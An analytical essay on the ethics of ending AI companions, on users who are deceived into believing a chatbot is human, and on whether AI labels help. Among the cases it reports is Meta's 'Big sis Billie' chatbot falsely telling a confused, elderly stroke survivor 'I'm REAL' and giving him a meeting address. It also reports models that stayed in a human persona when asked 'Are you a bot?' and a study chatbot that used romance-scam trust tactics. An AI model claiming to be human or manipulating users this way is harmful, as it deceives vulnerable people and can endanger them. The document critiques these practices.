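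Grief also doesn't show whether someone is worse off in the long run. Chen, who lost a Doubao character modelled on her ex-boyfriend, grieved for it but also thought it had stopped her from moving on. People often mourn relationships that were bad for them. A user who cries for a week might be seeing more of her friends a few months later, and one who shows little distress might have lost the only thing that helped her cope at night.

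To learn how losing a companion affects users, researchers would need to survey them before and after the loss. When a company announces a closing date, researchers could immediately survey a random sample of its users, including those who never post anywhere, and contact the same people again over the following year. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice in February 2026, which would have been long enough to start such a study.

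## What does a company owe users when it ends a companion?

Some users grieve when a company changes or closes their companion, but grief alone doesn't create a duty for the company. People also grieve when a television series ends, and few would say the studio owed them another season. The case for special duties depends on what the company did beforehand.

### Why a company might owe something

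Companies that sell AI companions invite people to rely on them. In their study of Replika's 2023 update, De Freitas and colleagues quote the app's marketing line, "Always here to listen and talk", and list a lifetime subscription at $299.99. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that people who deliberately or carelessly lead someone to expect something must take reasonable steps to protect that person from a serious loss if it isn't going to happen. They can do this by meeting the expectation, but a timely warning or compensation may be enough. On this view, Denise's company doesn't have to run her companion, Callum, for ever, but it can't switch him off overnight after advertising permanence.

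The company also made money from the attachment. Denise renews because she is fond of Callum, so it seems fair for the company to spend some of her money on a decent ending. This argument doesn't apply to a company that has always lost money, but the argument about reliance does.

A company also owes users something because it controls the ending. Only the company knows that an ending is coming, and only the company can delay it, explain it or save the old version. The political philosopher Robert Goodin holds that we have special responsibilities to people who are particularly vulnerable to our choices, whether or not we promised them anything. De Freitas similarly told Boles that attachment to an AI isn't a problem in itself but leaves users open to harm from what the company does.

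A company with thousands of users can be sure that some will be isolated or in crisis on the day their companion shuts down. It can't reliably tell which ones, but it should plan the ending with them in mind.

These reasons apply less to general assistants, whose makers never offered a companion, but a company's duties can still grow with what it knows about its users. In August 2025, OpenAI could plausibly say that it hadn't realised how attached some people were to GPT-4o. That was no longer plausible in January 2026, when it announced the model's retirement and wrote that it had learned more about how people used GPT-4o, and that some preferred its warmth (OpenAI, 2026).

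### Why it might not

Users agree to terms of service that usually let a company change or stop the service whenever it likes. Those terms may settle what the company can legally do, but few people read them, and the advertisements often give the opposite impression. Having the right to end a service also doesn't excuse ending it badly, just as an employer entitled to dismiss someone would still behave shabbily by doing it by text message on Christmas Eve.

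Requiring companies to keep every companion running would be unreasonable. Running a model costs money for as long as anyone uses it, and a founder who has run out of savings shouldn't have to carry on because customers love the product. Heavy duties might also leave the market to large companies that can afford them. These objections are much weaker against a duty to give users a few weeks' notice and a copy of their chats.

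Companies sometimes have to act fast for safety. If a chatbot is encouraging self-harm, a month's notice would expose users to another month of it. That is a good reason to skip the notice, but the company still owes users an explanation.

Some companies might also argue that they shouldn't prolong a harmful bond. Chen thought her Doubao character had kept her from moving on, so three more months with it might not have helped her. But even a harmful bond can be dangerous to break suddenly. Doctors taper some sedatives even for patients who should never have started them, though nobody has shown whether companion users also need a gradual ending or do better with a sudden one. The company is also a poor judge of whether a bond is harmful, because its answer may depend on whether the bond is making it money or exposing it to lawsuits.

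### Four analogies

Some users describe losing a companion as a forced break-up. People may leave a partner for almost any reason, owing them at most honesty and some kindness, because nobody should have to share their life and body with someone against their will. A company closing an app has no comparable stake. The company is also taking Callum away from Denise, which is more like an employer posting her boyfriend overseas than like her boyfriend leaving her.

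Therapists, like companion companies, have paying clients who may come to depend on them. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists end therapy when a client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit, or would be harmed by continuing. Even when therapy is harmful, they should normally counsel the client about the ending first and suggest other providers where appropriate, though they can stop at once if the client threatens them.

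The comparison with therapy fails because a therapist has assessed the client and is usually working towards an ending from the start, whereas Denise's company has never assessed her and sold her a companion with no planned ending. A goodbye modelled on therapy might also suggest a clinical competence that the company doesn't have.

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, had an experimental brain implant that warned her of seizures, and she came to regard it as part of herself. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, surgeons removed it, even though she had tried to buy it. Like Denise, she depended on something that only one company could support. But removing her implant required surgery, and the implant gave her a clear medical benefit, while the benefits of companions are uncertain.

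Under the Declaration of Helsinki, an international statement of research ethics, sponsors of clinical trials must arrange in advance to provide for participants who will still need a treatment that helped them after the trial ends. Companion companies could sensibly do something similar and plan how they would end a companion before they launch it.

Sony's robot dog Aibo is the closest commercial case. Sony stopped repairing the original models in 2014, and some owners held funerals for theirs at a Buddhist temple. Others had theirs repaired by former Sony engineers, who salvaged parts from broken ones. These repairs were possible because owners had the whole robot, and it worked without Sony. Denise has nothing she could take to a repairer, so the company behind her companion is the only one that can help. It arguably owes her more help than Sony owed its customers.

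### Notice, explanation and winding down

Advance notice lets users save their chats, say goodbye and arrange company for the first few nights afterwards. Users of the companion app Soulmate managed much of this in about a week, but anyone in hospital that week might have missed the chance. A month would be safer, though nobody has tested how long is best, and a long countdown could be an ordeal for someone who can think of nothing else.

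Explaining a change takes a company almost no time or money. The explanation should cover what has changed, why, and whether the company might reverse it. The last point matters because users in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, the MIT study of Reddit posts, often got stuck trying to undo a change they thought was reversible. A company that has decided it won't reverse the change should say so plainly, even if leaving users with vague hope would mean fewer cancellations. The posts can't prove that a clearer message would have helped these users stop trying.

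The MIT researchers suggest that a company winding down a companion run the old and new models side by side for a while, or use a "sunset mode" in which the companion mentions coming changes. They also suggest that companies assess, before each major update, how users are likely to understand it.

Gradual change can backfire, though, as GPT-4o users found when OpenAI began sending some of their messages to a stricter model. It seems better to give people less and less time with an unchanged companion, as Character.AI did with teenagers, or to let them switch between two versions. Nobody has compared either method with an abrupt ending.

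### Getting the old version back

De Freitas and colleagues asked participants to imagine an update that either turned a companion cold or left it the same. To test a remedy inspired by Replika's decision to restore its old version, they told half of each group that the company would let them return to the original. The table gives average mourning scores out of 100.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return |
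|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turned cold | 51 | 39 |

The offer to go back reduced expected mourning for the cold companion by 12 points, or about a quarter. But people who could go back still expected to mourn more than twice as much as people whose companion hadn't changed. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that companies would do better to avoid such changes, and to test whether users still recognise the companion before releasing an update.

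When nothing had changed, the offer to go back had the opposite effect, doubling a low score. The researchers think it may have made people suspect a hidden difference. A company that added "you can always go back" to every small bug fix might therefore worry users for no reason.

Most participants had no subscription, and none got a companion back. They rated only the offer, so the experiment can't show whether a restored companion would feel the same after weeks of rejection. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, evidently thought it would. She said the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

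De Freitas and colleagues suggest giving users a version history so they could choose an earlier model. That would work for an update that people simply dislike, but not if the company can't afford to run several models or if the old version was dangerous.

### Export, transfer and human support

An export gives the user a copy of the chats and, ideally, of the persona's description and the app's notes. The MIT researchers recommend open, readable formats. An export is fully adequate as a keepsake but limited as a way to keep the companion alive. 爱范儿's Chinese article *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* ("When an AI companion company dies", 2026) points out that a chat log preserves what a character said but not how it would answer next.

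Users who move a companion to another company's chatbot run into this problem. People interviewed by Lee and colleagues found Claude "nice" but less spontaneous than their companion had been on GPT-4o, and Grok too much like a "frat-boy". Some kept long documents about the companion's history and used agreed "anchor words" to bring back its old manner. Some people may find this work satisfying, while others may be caught in the repair loop that the MIT study describes. A company should still hand over the file, because the user is better placed than the company to decide what to do with it.

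A direct transfer, like Doubao's to Maoxiang, saves users the work of moving, but the company should ask each user first, as in the Character.AI sale. Offering only its own replacement app is partly a way to keep customers.

Human support may matter most to a few people, but it has the least evidence behind it. None of the studies of companion loss has tested whether it helps. In 2023, Replika's forum moderators posted hotline links. A company could at least post these itself and have staff answer messages for the first few weeks. The MIT researchers want product teams to include experts in grief and mental health from the start.

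### The MIT design principles

*"Death" of a Chatbot* also proposes four principles for designing endings. The researchers illustrate them with mock-up screens in which the companion is a small cloud, because people already know that clouds form and disperse.

| Principle | Problem | Example from the mock-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Closure, not ambiguous loss | Users can't tell whether the companion is gone | The companion proposes an ending, and a group ritual marks it |
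| Restoration, not rumination | Users keep trying to repair the companion | The app reviews what the user has learned and suggests "a new story" |
| Practice, not artificial intimacy | Role-play deepens attachment to a character | A labelled role-play mode, with an exit button, for rehearsing a real conversation |
| Relatedness, not dependency | Users swap one companion for the next | The app prompts the user to write to a friend they have lost touch with |

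The researchers haven't tested any of these designs with users and offer them as material for discussion. They also say that no major companion platform has built a deliberate ending.

The closure principle relies on the finding that people who ended the relationship themselves seemed to move on more easily. But they may have moved on more easily because they were already readier to leave, in which case a screen inviting Denise to end things with Callum wouldn't make her ready.

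Practice and relatedness are principles for the whole relationship, and they assume that a companion should lead users back to other people. That would suit a shy student, but it would help Denise less at three in the morning, when a prompt to contact a friend would mostly remind her that her friends are asleep. The researchers acknowledge that some users have no accepting community to return to, and that some may prefer AI relationships.

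### A goodbye from the companion

In one of the mock-ups, the companion says the connection has "a beginning, a middle, and an end", and that the skills the user practised "leave with you, not with me". This is kinder than silence, but it could also be manipulative. Denise trusts Callum more than she trusts his maker. If the company has decided to close the app and has Callum present the ending as a natural stage in her growth, it is using her attachment to make her accept a business decision. If manipulation is hidden influence, this could be a clear case, because the company leaves out the real reason for the ending.

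A farewell can go wrong in other ways. A cheerful goodbye might feel like rejection, and a sad one might leave Denise feeling that she had let Callum die. The company could use the farewell as an advertisement by having Callum say he hopes to see her on its new app. Some people are better off without a last conversation. One user in the MIT study, who had decided to quit, made a rule against "one last message" and kept to it with difficulty.

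The company can't avoid the problem by keeping Callum quiet, though. If Denise asks him on the last night whether he's frightened, the model will produce an answer, which might well be a plea if the company has given it no guidance. The company should therefore announce the ending and its reasons in its own name first, then let users choose whether to say goodbye. Callum could be as warm as usual, but he shouldn't claim that he made the decision, say that he will suffer, or sell anything. These limits follow from the arguments about manipulation, not from any trial of farewells.

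### What AI companies promise about old models

OpenAI and Anthropic retire models regularly and publish policies about it, mostly for developers who build products on them.

| Company and customers | Notice promised | After retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, developers | At least 6 months for most models, 3 for specialised ones, perhaps 2 weeks for previews | Some may be able to pay for continued access |
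| OpenAI, ChatGPT users | No minimum period, but a promise to be clear about what is changing and when | Old chats continue on a newer model |
| Anthropic, developers | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Anthropic keeps the model but doesn't promise access |

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o shows how much better it treats developers than people with companions, although it allows itself to give developers shorter notice where safety or compliance requires it. In late 2025 it gave developers about three months' warning that it would retire a chat version of the model in mid-February, according to VentureBeat. ChatGPT users got 15 days' notice. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave three months' notice even for GPT-5, which left ChatGPT on the same day. Businesses could keep using GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots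 until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Businesses need time to test their software, which explains why developers got long notice but not why everyone else got short notice. OpenAI may have thought that switching chat models would be easy for users. It wrote that losing GPT-4o would feel "frustrating for some users", which is a fair description for people who liked the model's prose but too mild for people who had married it.

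OpenAI is now ending the developer version too. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down the remaining GPT-4o models on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, though its policy appears to promise six for models of this kind. People who rebuilt a companion on the developer service will then lose it again.

Anthropic gives less notice than the six months OpenAI gives, but it promises more about preservation. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, it promises to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include the loss to users who value a particular model, as well as safety, research and the possibility that models have interests of their own. Storing the weights doesn't give users a companion to talk to, but it means the model could be restored.

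Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them. In a trial of the process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for more support for users attached to particular models, and the company published a page advising users to try newer models early, compare old and new models side by side, and let the new model search their past chats. This advice is practical for users who like a certain style, but less helpful for those who think the companion itself has gone.

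Anthropic went further once, when it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, partly because many people loved it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes no such promise for other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number. The 60-day minimum in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* applies to a list of developer platforms that doesn't include the Claude app, where most people with a companion on Claude presumably talk to it.

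### When there is no time

If a company learns that, since a recent update, some of its personas have been agreeing with users who say they want to die, it should stop those personas the same day. If the previous version was safe, the company can restore it, and nearly everyone keeps their companion. If the older versions have the same fault, the company has to take the service offline.

When a company has to shut down a companion immediately because it can't trust the model, it can't give users notice or let the companion say goodbye. It still owes them an explanation that same evening, in its own name, with a date by which they will hear more. Helpline numbers and staff to answer messages matter more than usual, because the users most at risk have just lost the companion they talked to. Chat exports and refunds can wait a week, provided the company keeps the chats safe. Once the company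 knows whether the companions are coming back, it should tell users, even if they aren't.

The emergency has to be real. A company that has known about a problem or a deadline for months, as the Chinese companies had in 2026, can't blame it for a lack of notice. (China now makes notice a legal duty.)

### When there is no money

An insolvent company may have plenty of time but little choice, because it has to consider its creditors' interests. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to 爱范儿, so Disney's $20 million offer would have covered little more than two months of losses.

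The company still met its easier duties fairly well. In *An Update on Character.ai*, it told users within a day, offered exports and linked to support resources. It said only that it intended to warn subscribers before any change to paid features. A company in that position should at least stop selling long subscriptions it may not be able to honour. Its later *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reproduced the court's formal notice of the sale, which opens in the language of "the above-captioned debtor". This gave users notice, but it hardly explains to a 19-year-old whether a character will still be there at Christmas.

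Users' privacy was less well protected, because their data is part of what a buyer pays for. The 48-page form for bidders left out all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had requested, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the proposed deal with Smirks and Pangs, the eventual winner, depended on a court order transferring users' chats without asking for their consent again. But the sale will exclude minors' accounts, according to 24matins' *Character.AI bradée après sa faillite* (2026).

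A company can't easily put users first once it is insolvent, so it has to set money aside for them earlier. The amount needn't be large. Suppose Denise's company has 50,000 subscribers paying $70 a year, and each companion costs $2 a month to run. Sixty days of service would cost $200,000, or about 6 percent of a year's revenue. The company would have to keep that money somewhere its creditors couldn't reach, such as a trust. Anthropic's promise to keep old models doesn't cover insolvency either, because it lasts only as long as the company does.

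A company that has set aside no money for a shutdown may still be able to release what other people need to keep its companion running. The maker of the children's robot Moxie did this by publishing software that let owners run the robot from a home computer.

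## What if the user believes the companion is a person?

Denise has always known that her companion, Callum, is software. Some people who become attached to a chatbot don't know it is software, and others know but no longer fully believe it. Users can mistake a chatbot for a person in four ways, which need different remedies.

Sometimes the company doesn't tell users that they are talking to a chatbot. A dating site, for example, might give a chatbot a woman's name and photograph. In other cases, the company labels the chatbot as AI, but the chatbot claims to be human when the user asks. The user may well find that answer more convincing than the label.

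A user can also know an app is software and still come to believe it has a mind, or that a real person is typing. Freire and colleagues compare perceiving a mind behind fluent language to seeing faces in clouds. The company knows whether a person is typing, though it may not know whether the model has inner states.

Finally, age, illness or a crisis can leave someone unable to understand a label that would be clear to Denise. These situations can overlap, as they did for a New Jersey man who died in 2025.

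### Thongbue Wongbandue and Big sis Billie

Thongbue Wongbandue, known as Bue, was a 76-year-old former chef. A stroke in 2017 had ended his career, and by early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. The Reuters investigation *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) draws on interviews with his family and the transcript of his chats.

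Big sis Billie was a Facebook Messenger chatbot whose character Meta itself had created. Bue's first message was the letter "T", apparently a typo. The chatbot flirted with him from then on, although he never asked for romance and at one point suggested that they meet before going any further. He told it he had had a stroke and was confused. It proposed a meeting, and when he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It also gave him an address in New York and a door code.

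On 25 March, his family spent the day trying to keep him at home. That evening, hurrying with his suitcase to catch a train, he fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

Meta put a notice at the top of the conversation saying that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under Billie's name in small type. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared next to the profile picture. A confused man could easily have taken the check mark as proof that Billie was a real woman.

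Bue's daughter, Julie, thinks he probably wouldn't have believed that someone was waiting for him if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real. Nobody can be sure, since he also ignored everything his family said that day. But he asked several times whether it was real, so he was evidently still unsure despite the labels, and a truthful answer might have strengthened his doubts.

Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, more than 200 pages long, didn't prohibit them from claiming to be real people or suggesting meetings. When Reuters asked about the rules in August 2025, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic role-play with children. It kept the provisions allowing false information and romantic role-play with adults, and wouldn't say why its chatbots could claim to be human. Four months after Bue's death, Billie was still claiming to be human, and invited a Reuters reporter to a real rooftop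 bar in Manhattan.

### How easily models pass as human

Bue's illness made him easier to mislead, but healthy adults also mistake chatbots for people. In a three-party Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a model at the same time and has to decide which one is the person. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a series of these tests by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that they recruited 126 students and 158 people online for five-minute conversations, then another 205 people for fifteen-minute ones.

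Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a similar test in Finnish that May, with 36 participants and no time limit. They expected the model to fail, because models learn from far less Finnish than English.

| Test | Model | How often judges took the model for the human |
|---|---|---|
| English, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| English, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
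| English, 5 minutes | ELIZA, from the 1960s | 23% |
| English, 15 minutes | GPT-5 with a persona | 59% |
| Finnish, no time limit | ChatGPT 5.2 with a persona | 44%, with 8% undecided |

In the five-minute tests, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person nearly three times out of four when it was told to play an introverted young person who used internet slang. The Finnish result is less certain because it rests on only 36 final judgments. Its margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, so the judges could have done somewhat better than chance.

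Bergen took the low score without a persona to mean that models can seem human but may not know how to. The Finnish test casts some doubt on that, because ChatGPT wrote its own persona instructions. Companion apps supply a persona anyway, though it usually isn't meant to fool anyone.

The clues that people trust can mislead them. Segersven and Henttonen found that judges who went by language, especially colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right. Judges did better when they asked questions that probed the known weaknesses of models. In the English tests, judges tended to take typos and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human, but a developer can easily tell a model to produce both.

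All these judges knew that one of their partners was a machine, but the participants in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) didn't. They volunteered for what they thought was a study of how people form relationships online, and texted two partners for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. One partner was a trained university employee, and the other was a chatbot built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The conversations were friendly, not romantic, but followed the methods romance scammers use to build trust.

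The 22 people who finished reported trusting the chatbot more than the human, and sent it most of their messages. On the last day, the chatbot and the human each asked them to install a harmless app. About ten people (46 percent) did so for the chatbot and four (18 percent) for the human.

The study doesn't establish that chatbots are generally better at winning trust, because the sample was tiny, the two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners were chatting as part of their jobs. It is better evidence that a chatbot can pass as human for a week. Some volunteers became suspicious, but nearly all of them decided that their partner was human. When the researchers revealed that one partner was AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly said which. The researchers attribute this to hindsight bias, but the volunteers may also have noticed clues earlier without having a reason to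 connect them.

Asking the chatbot may not help either. The researchers told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as human, then asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times. None ever admitted to being a bot. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### Fake profiles and borrowed names

Dating services used fake profiles well before language models could write convincing messages. The FTC (2016), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Ashley Madison had used fake profiles of women until August 2014 to persuade visitors to become paying members, which they had to do before they could send messages. The site's operators paid $1.6 million to settle this and other charges, most of which concerned a data breach.

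On OnlyFans, where subscribers pay to see and message creators, the person in the profile may be real, but someone or something else may be writing the messages. Vice's *OnlyFans Sued by Men Claiming Models Used Chatters to Talk to Them* reports that creators with too many messages hand them over to chatbots or hired impersonators. Subscribers sued, saying they would have paid less or not subscribed if they had known.

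In May 2026, a federal court in California rejected most of the subscribers' claims against OnlyFans, according to *contract, 230, and lack of specificity defeat “chat scam” claims against OnlyFans* (2026). The site had advertised "Direct message with this user", but the court found that this wasn't part of the contract. The fraud claim failed because OnlyFans had disclosed the use of third parties. A privacy claim survived against the agencies that manage creators' accounts, because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that the agencies let hired writers see subscribers' names, photographs and viewing choices. A subscriber who thought he was confiding in one woman may have been writing to several hired writers.

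Using AI to write messages under your own name isn't always deceptive in this way. If a man Denise met online had a chatbot fix his spelling or improve a joke, he would still have read her messages and meant his replies. If it answered her while he slept, he wouldn't know what she had told him. Denise could probably forgive him for getting help with his wording, but she is relying on him to have read her messages.

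### What did the user agree to?

Suppose Martin, a 61-year-old widower, has spent five months writing to Elena on a dating site. Elena is a chatbot that the site runs, and nobody has told him. He has exchanged sexual messages with her, told her about his drinking, spent $900 on message credits and given up his Thursday choir.

Consent is normally valid only if the other party discloses what matters to the decision, the person understands it, and the choice is voluntary. Bromwich and Millum stress in *Lies, Control, and Consent* (2018) that disclosure and understanding are separate requirements. Martin's site failed to disclose what mattered, so he could not understand what he was doing. Nobody forced him, but a lie can also make a choice less voluntary by letting the liar control the decision.

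To consent is to waive a right, such as the right to keep others out of your home or private life. The site clearly needed Martin's consent to take his money and learn his secrets, but he was paying to talk to a woman, and he meant to tell one person about his drinking, not a company. It also needed his consent for the sexual messages, even though nobody touched him, because people have a right to choose whom they are intimate with. It didn't need his permission for him to spend Thursdays at his keyboard, but it still wronged him by luring him away from the choir under false pretences.

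In *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, Dougherty (2013) argues that deception voids consent whenever it hides a deal-breaker, meaning a fact that would have made the person refuse. His main concern is sex, but he also gives the example of Aisha, who wants to leave her Chihuahua in the flat of someone who loathes Chihuahuas. She says the dog is a Great Dane, and the flat's owner gives her the key, but has agreed only to a Great Dane. Likewise, if Martin would never have knowingly written to a chatbot, he agreed only to write to a woman named Elena, and the site had no valid permission to take his money or his secrets.

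A difficulty for this view is that almost anything can be a deal-breaker. Tilton and Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, describe a woman who pretends to like the art of her date's daughter. If her date wouldn't otherwise have slept with her, Dougherty has to say the date didn't consent, which most people would find hard to believe. Jubb (2017), in *Consent and Deception*, also defends the common view that some of these deceptions are much less serious than others.

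Tilton and Ichikawa instead ask what the person agreed to, given what such agreements conventionally mean. This also favours Martin, because talking to Elena on a dating site means talking to a human being, so what he agreed to never happened. Most people would probably agree with him. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) summarises research by Sommers, who found that people see less consent when a lie concerns the basic nature of an agreement than when it concerns the terms, even if the terms matter more to the victim. Talking to a human is basic to using a dating site, but hardly to using a help page for returning shoes.

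The two accounts disagree about someone who wouldn't have minded that the companion was an AI. Several participants in *'My Dataset of Love'* (2025), a study of romance between people and AI, rejected the idea of an AI partner but said they would be open to one if they didn't know it was AI. If Martin would have carried on had he known, then on Dougherty's view nothing was wrong with his consent. On Tilton and Ichikawa's view, he may still have agreed to something other than what he got. Their view is the better rule for a company, because a company can't tell in advance which customers won't mind and could ask them.

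People misjudge human partners too, and nobody thinks this cancels everything they agreed to. But being mistaken is different from being deceived. Bromwich and Millum discuss a woman who stores a friend's antique skis when neither of them knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin. She would have refused if she had known, yet it seems odd to say that she didn't consent. Someone who thinks her boyfriend is braver than he is has made a similar mistake. Martin's site, however, lied to him. Saying that everyone knows dating sites are full of bots doesn't excuse the lie because, as Dougherty points out, a type of fraud doesn't become acceptable by becoming common. The cases also differ because a misjudged human partner at least exists and can be asked to explain.

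By the same distinction, a company that labels its chatbot clearly and never contradicts the label hasn't deceived a user who overlooks it. But Bromwich and Millum hold that anyone with good reason to doubt another person's consent has to check, as a doctor must when a patient seems confused after a head injury. Meta had very good reason to check, because Bue told the chatbot that he had had a stroke and was confused, and then asked whether it was real.

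### Finding out

If Martin discovers the truth, his loss will differ from that of companion users whose app closes. Denise could lose Callum and still have known what he was, and she might hope to get the old version back, but Martin has nobody to get back. He remembers Elena's brother in Lisbon and the night she stayed up with him, and he will have to work out which parts of the last five months really happened, though his feelings and everything he told her were real.

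One volunteer in the week-long study suspected that their partner was an AI because the replies were so kind. The volunteer asked and believed the denial. After learning that the partner was an AI, the volunteer wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

Martin's friends may be so surprised he was fooled that they don't notice he is grieving, or he may be too ashamed to tell them. The chatbot will still answer if he writes to it tonight. He might decide to continue, and he could now consent to that, but it would be a new relationship because he has only just learned what he is talking to.

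Very little research covers what happens to people after such a discovery. The volunteers in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* got an immediate explanation and the chance to delete their data, and the researchers recorded no cases of distress. But they had screened people for severe distress beforehand and kept the study to a week, partly to limit attachment. Learning the truth after five months with Elena could be much harder to get over.

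### How and when to tell someone

A company should tell people that the companion is not a person before they become attached. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) proposes that a machine get consent through a conversation that uses examples, so that people don't click past a user agreement. An app might ask a new user what would happen if they went to their companion's address. The answer would show whether the user had understood.

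The same paper raises the "Santa Claus AI" problem of when and how to tell a child that the system isn't a person. Parents usually let children work out the truth about Santa for themselves, but an AI companion, unlike Santa, can answer a child every night and collect the child's secrets. It seems safer if the child never believes the companion is a person.

If a user is already attached, the company should explain in its own name what the chatbot is, who has seen the messages and how to get a refund. It should do this when staff can reply, and it should stop charging the user at once. Nobody has tested which wording or timing is kindest.

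Delay is hard to justify. The researchers in the week-long study hid the truth because they couldn't have answered their question otherwise, and they had an ethics board's approval and a planned time to reveal it. A dating site has none of these justifications. Each week it waits, Martin spends more, confides more and has more to lose. The site is also a poor judge of whether he is too fragile to be told, because it profits from his not knowing.

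A short delay for the user's safety is easier to defend. If Martin writes that he wants to kill himself, the site should first put him in touch with a person who can help, and explain afterwards that Elena is a chatbot. But if he asks in the meantime whether she is human, the chatbot should gently tell him that she isn't and keep trying to connect him with a person. The truth could make things worse, and no study has compared its effects with those of a reassuring lie. But the lie would leave him depending on Elena, who can't call an ambulance or come to his door.

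A user whose memory is failing, for example from dementia, might forget being told that the companion is a chatbot and have to find out all over again. It would help more to change the chatbot so that it never claims to be human, starts a romance or suggests meeting in person.

Relatives could also help if they knew what was happening. In July 2026, Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly of the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026) cited Bue's death in letters to companies including OpenAI and Microsoft. They asked how the companies check that older and disabled users can tell AI responses from human ones, and whether they can alert family members to worrying conversations. Many older people would be furious if an app told their family about their romantic conversations, so it would be better to let users choose a trusted contact while they are well.

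Bue's family did everything they could think of to stop him, including hiding his phone and calling the police. But his wife thought he was going to meet someone who would rob him. The family found out about Billie only the next day, when they looked through his messages.

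## Do AI labels and reminders protect users?

AI disclosure means telling users, once or repeatedly, that they are talking to a machine. A company might put "AI" under the persona's name, keep a banner above the chat, or show a pop-up every few hours, as some laws now require. Disclosure would have spared Martin, the widower on the dating site, most of what he lost. Its effect on Denise is less clear, because she already knows that Callum is software.

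Supporters of disclosure hope it will correct a false belief, weaken an attachment, or get someone to take a break. The evidence for each of these effects is quite different.

### Correcting a false belief

Labels work well when people can't tell who wrote something. Gallegos and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed people political messages written by AI. Without a label, 39 percent thought a human had written the message and 31 percent thought AI had. With an AI label, 95 percent believed AI had written it.

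Most people who open a chatbot already know it is AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Some saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it, while a control group saw neither. In every group, 98 or 99 percent knew they had been talking to AI. Nearly 30 percent of the control group mistakenly remembered seeing a label.

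People who do need a label may not take it in. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) told participants the supposed author of the advice they were reading, then excluded those who couldn't recall what they had been told. This excluded nearly a third of participants, although one group had been given no author to remember. In a second experiment, the researchers repeated the label on every page with a small icon, and about one in six participants still failed the check. A label is also unlikely to work if the chatbot contradicts it, as Meta's did with Thongbue Wongbandue.

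### Weakening an attachment

Researchers test how a label affects people's feelings by keeping the words the same and changing only who is said to have written them.

In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people described a difficult situation of their own and received a reply. Replies written by AI made them feel more heard than replies written by humans, but they felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when both were truthfully labelled.

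Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people. AI wrote all the replies, but participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. The label mattered most for replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about the person, which make up much of what companion chatbots write.

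Researchers often report such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by how much individuals typically vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a plan for repeating one of the nine studies as a class project, gives the original effect as 0.34. With an effect that size, a random person from the human-label group would give a higher rating than one from the AI-label group about 60 percent of the time.

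The experiment most similar to companionship measured how close people felt to a stranger. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had German students spend about 15 minutes trading answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner. The partner's answers came from a person or from an AI playing an invented student. The researchers labelled the partner as human for some participants and as AI for others, regardless of which it was. Closeness averaged 4.17 on a nine-point scale with the human label and 3.72 with the AI label.

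The students still grew closer to a partner they thought was an AI, by 1.03 points during the exchange, compared with 1.21 points when they thought the partner was human. They also wrote shorter answers to the supposed AI, about 182 words in total compared with 198, so they may have felt less close partly because they put in less effort.

Two other studies help show how consistent the effect is. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) varied the label on medical advice. In *Beyond the Assigned Label*, Ebrahimi, Weisker and colleagues (2026) varied the label in a live session with a mental-health chatbot.

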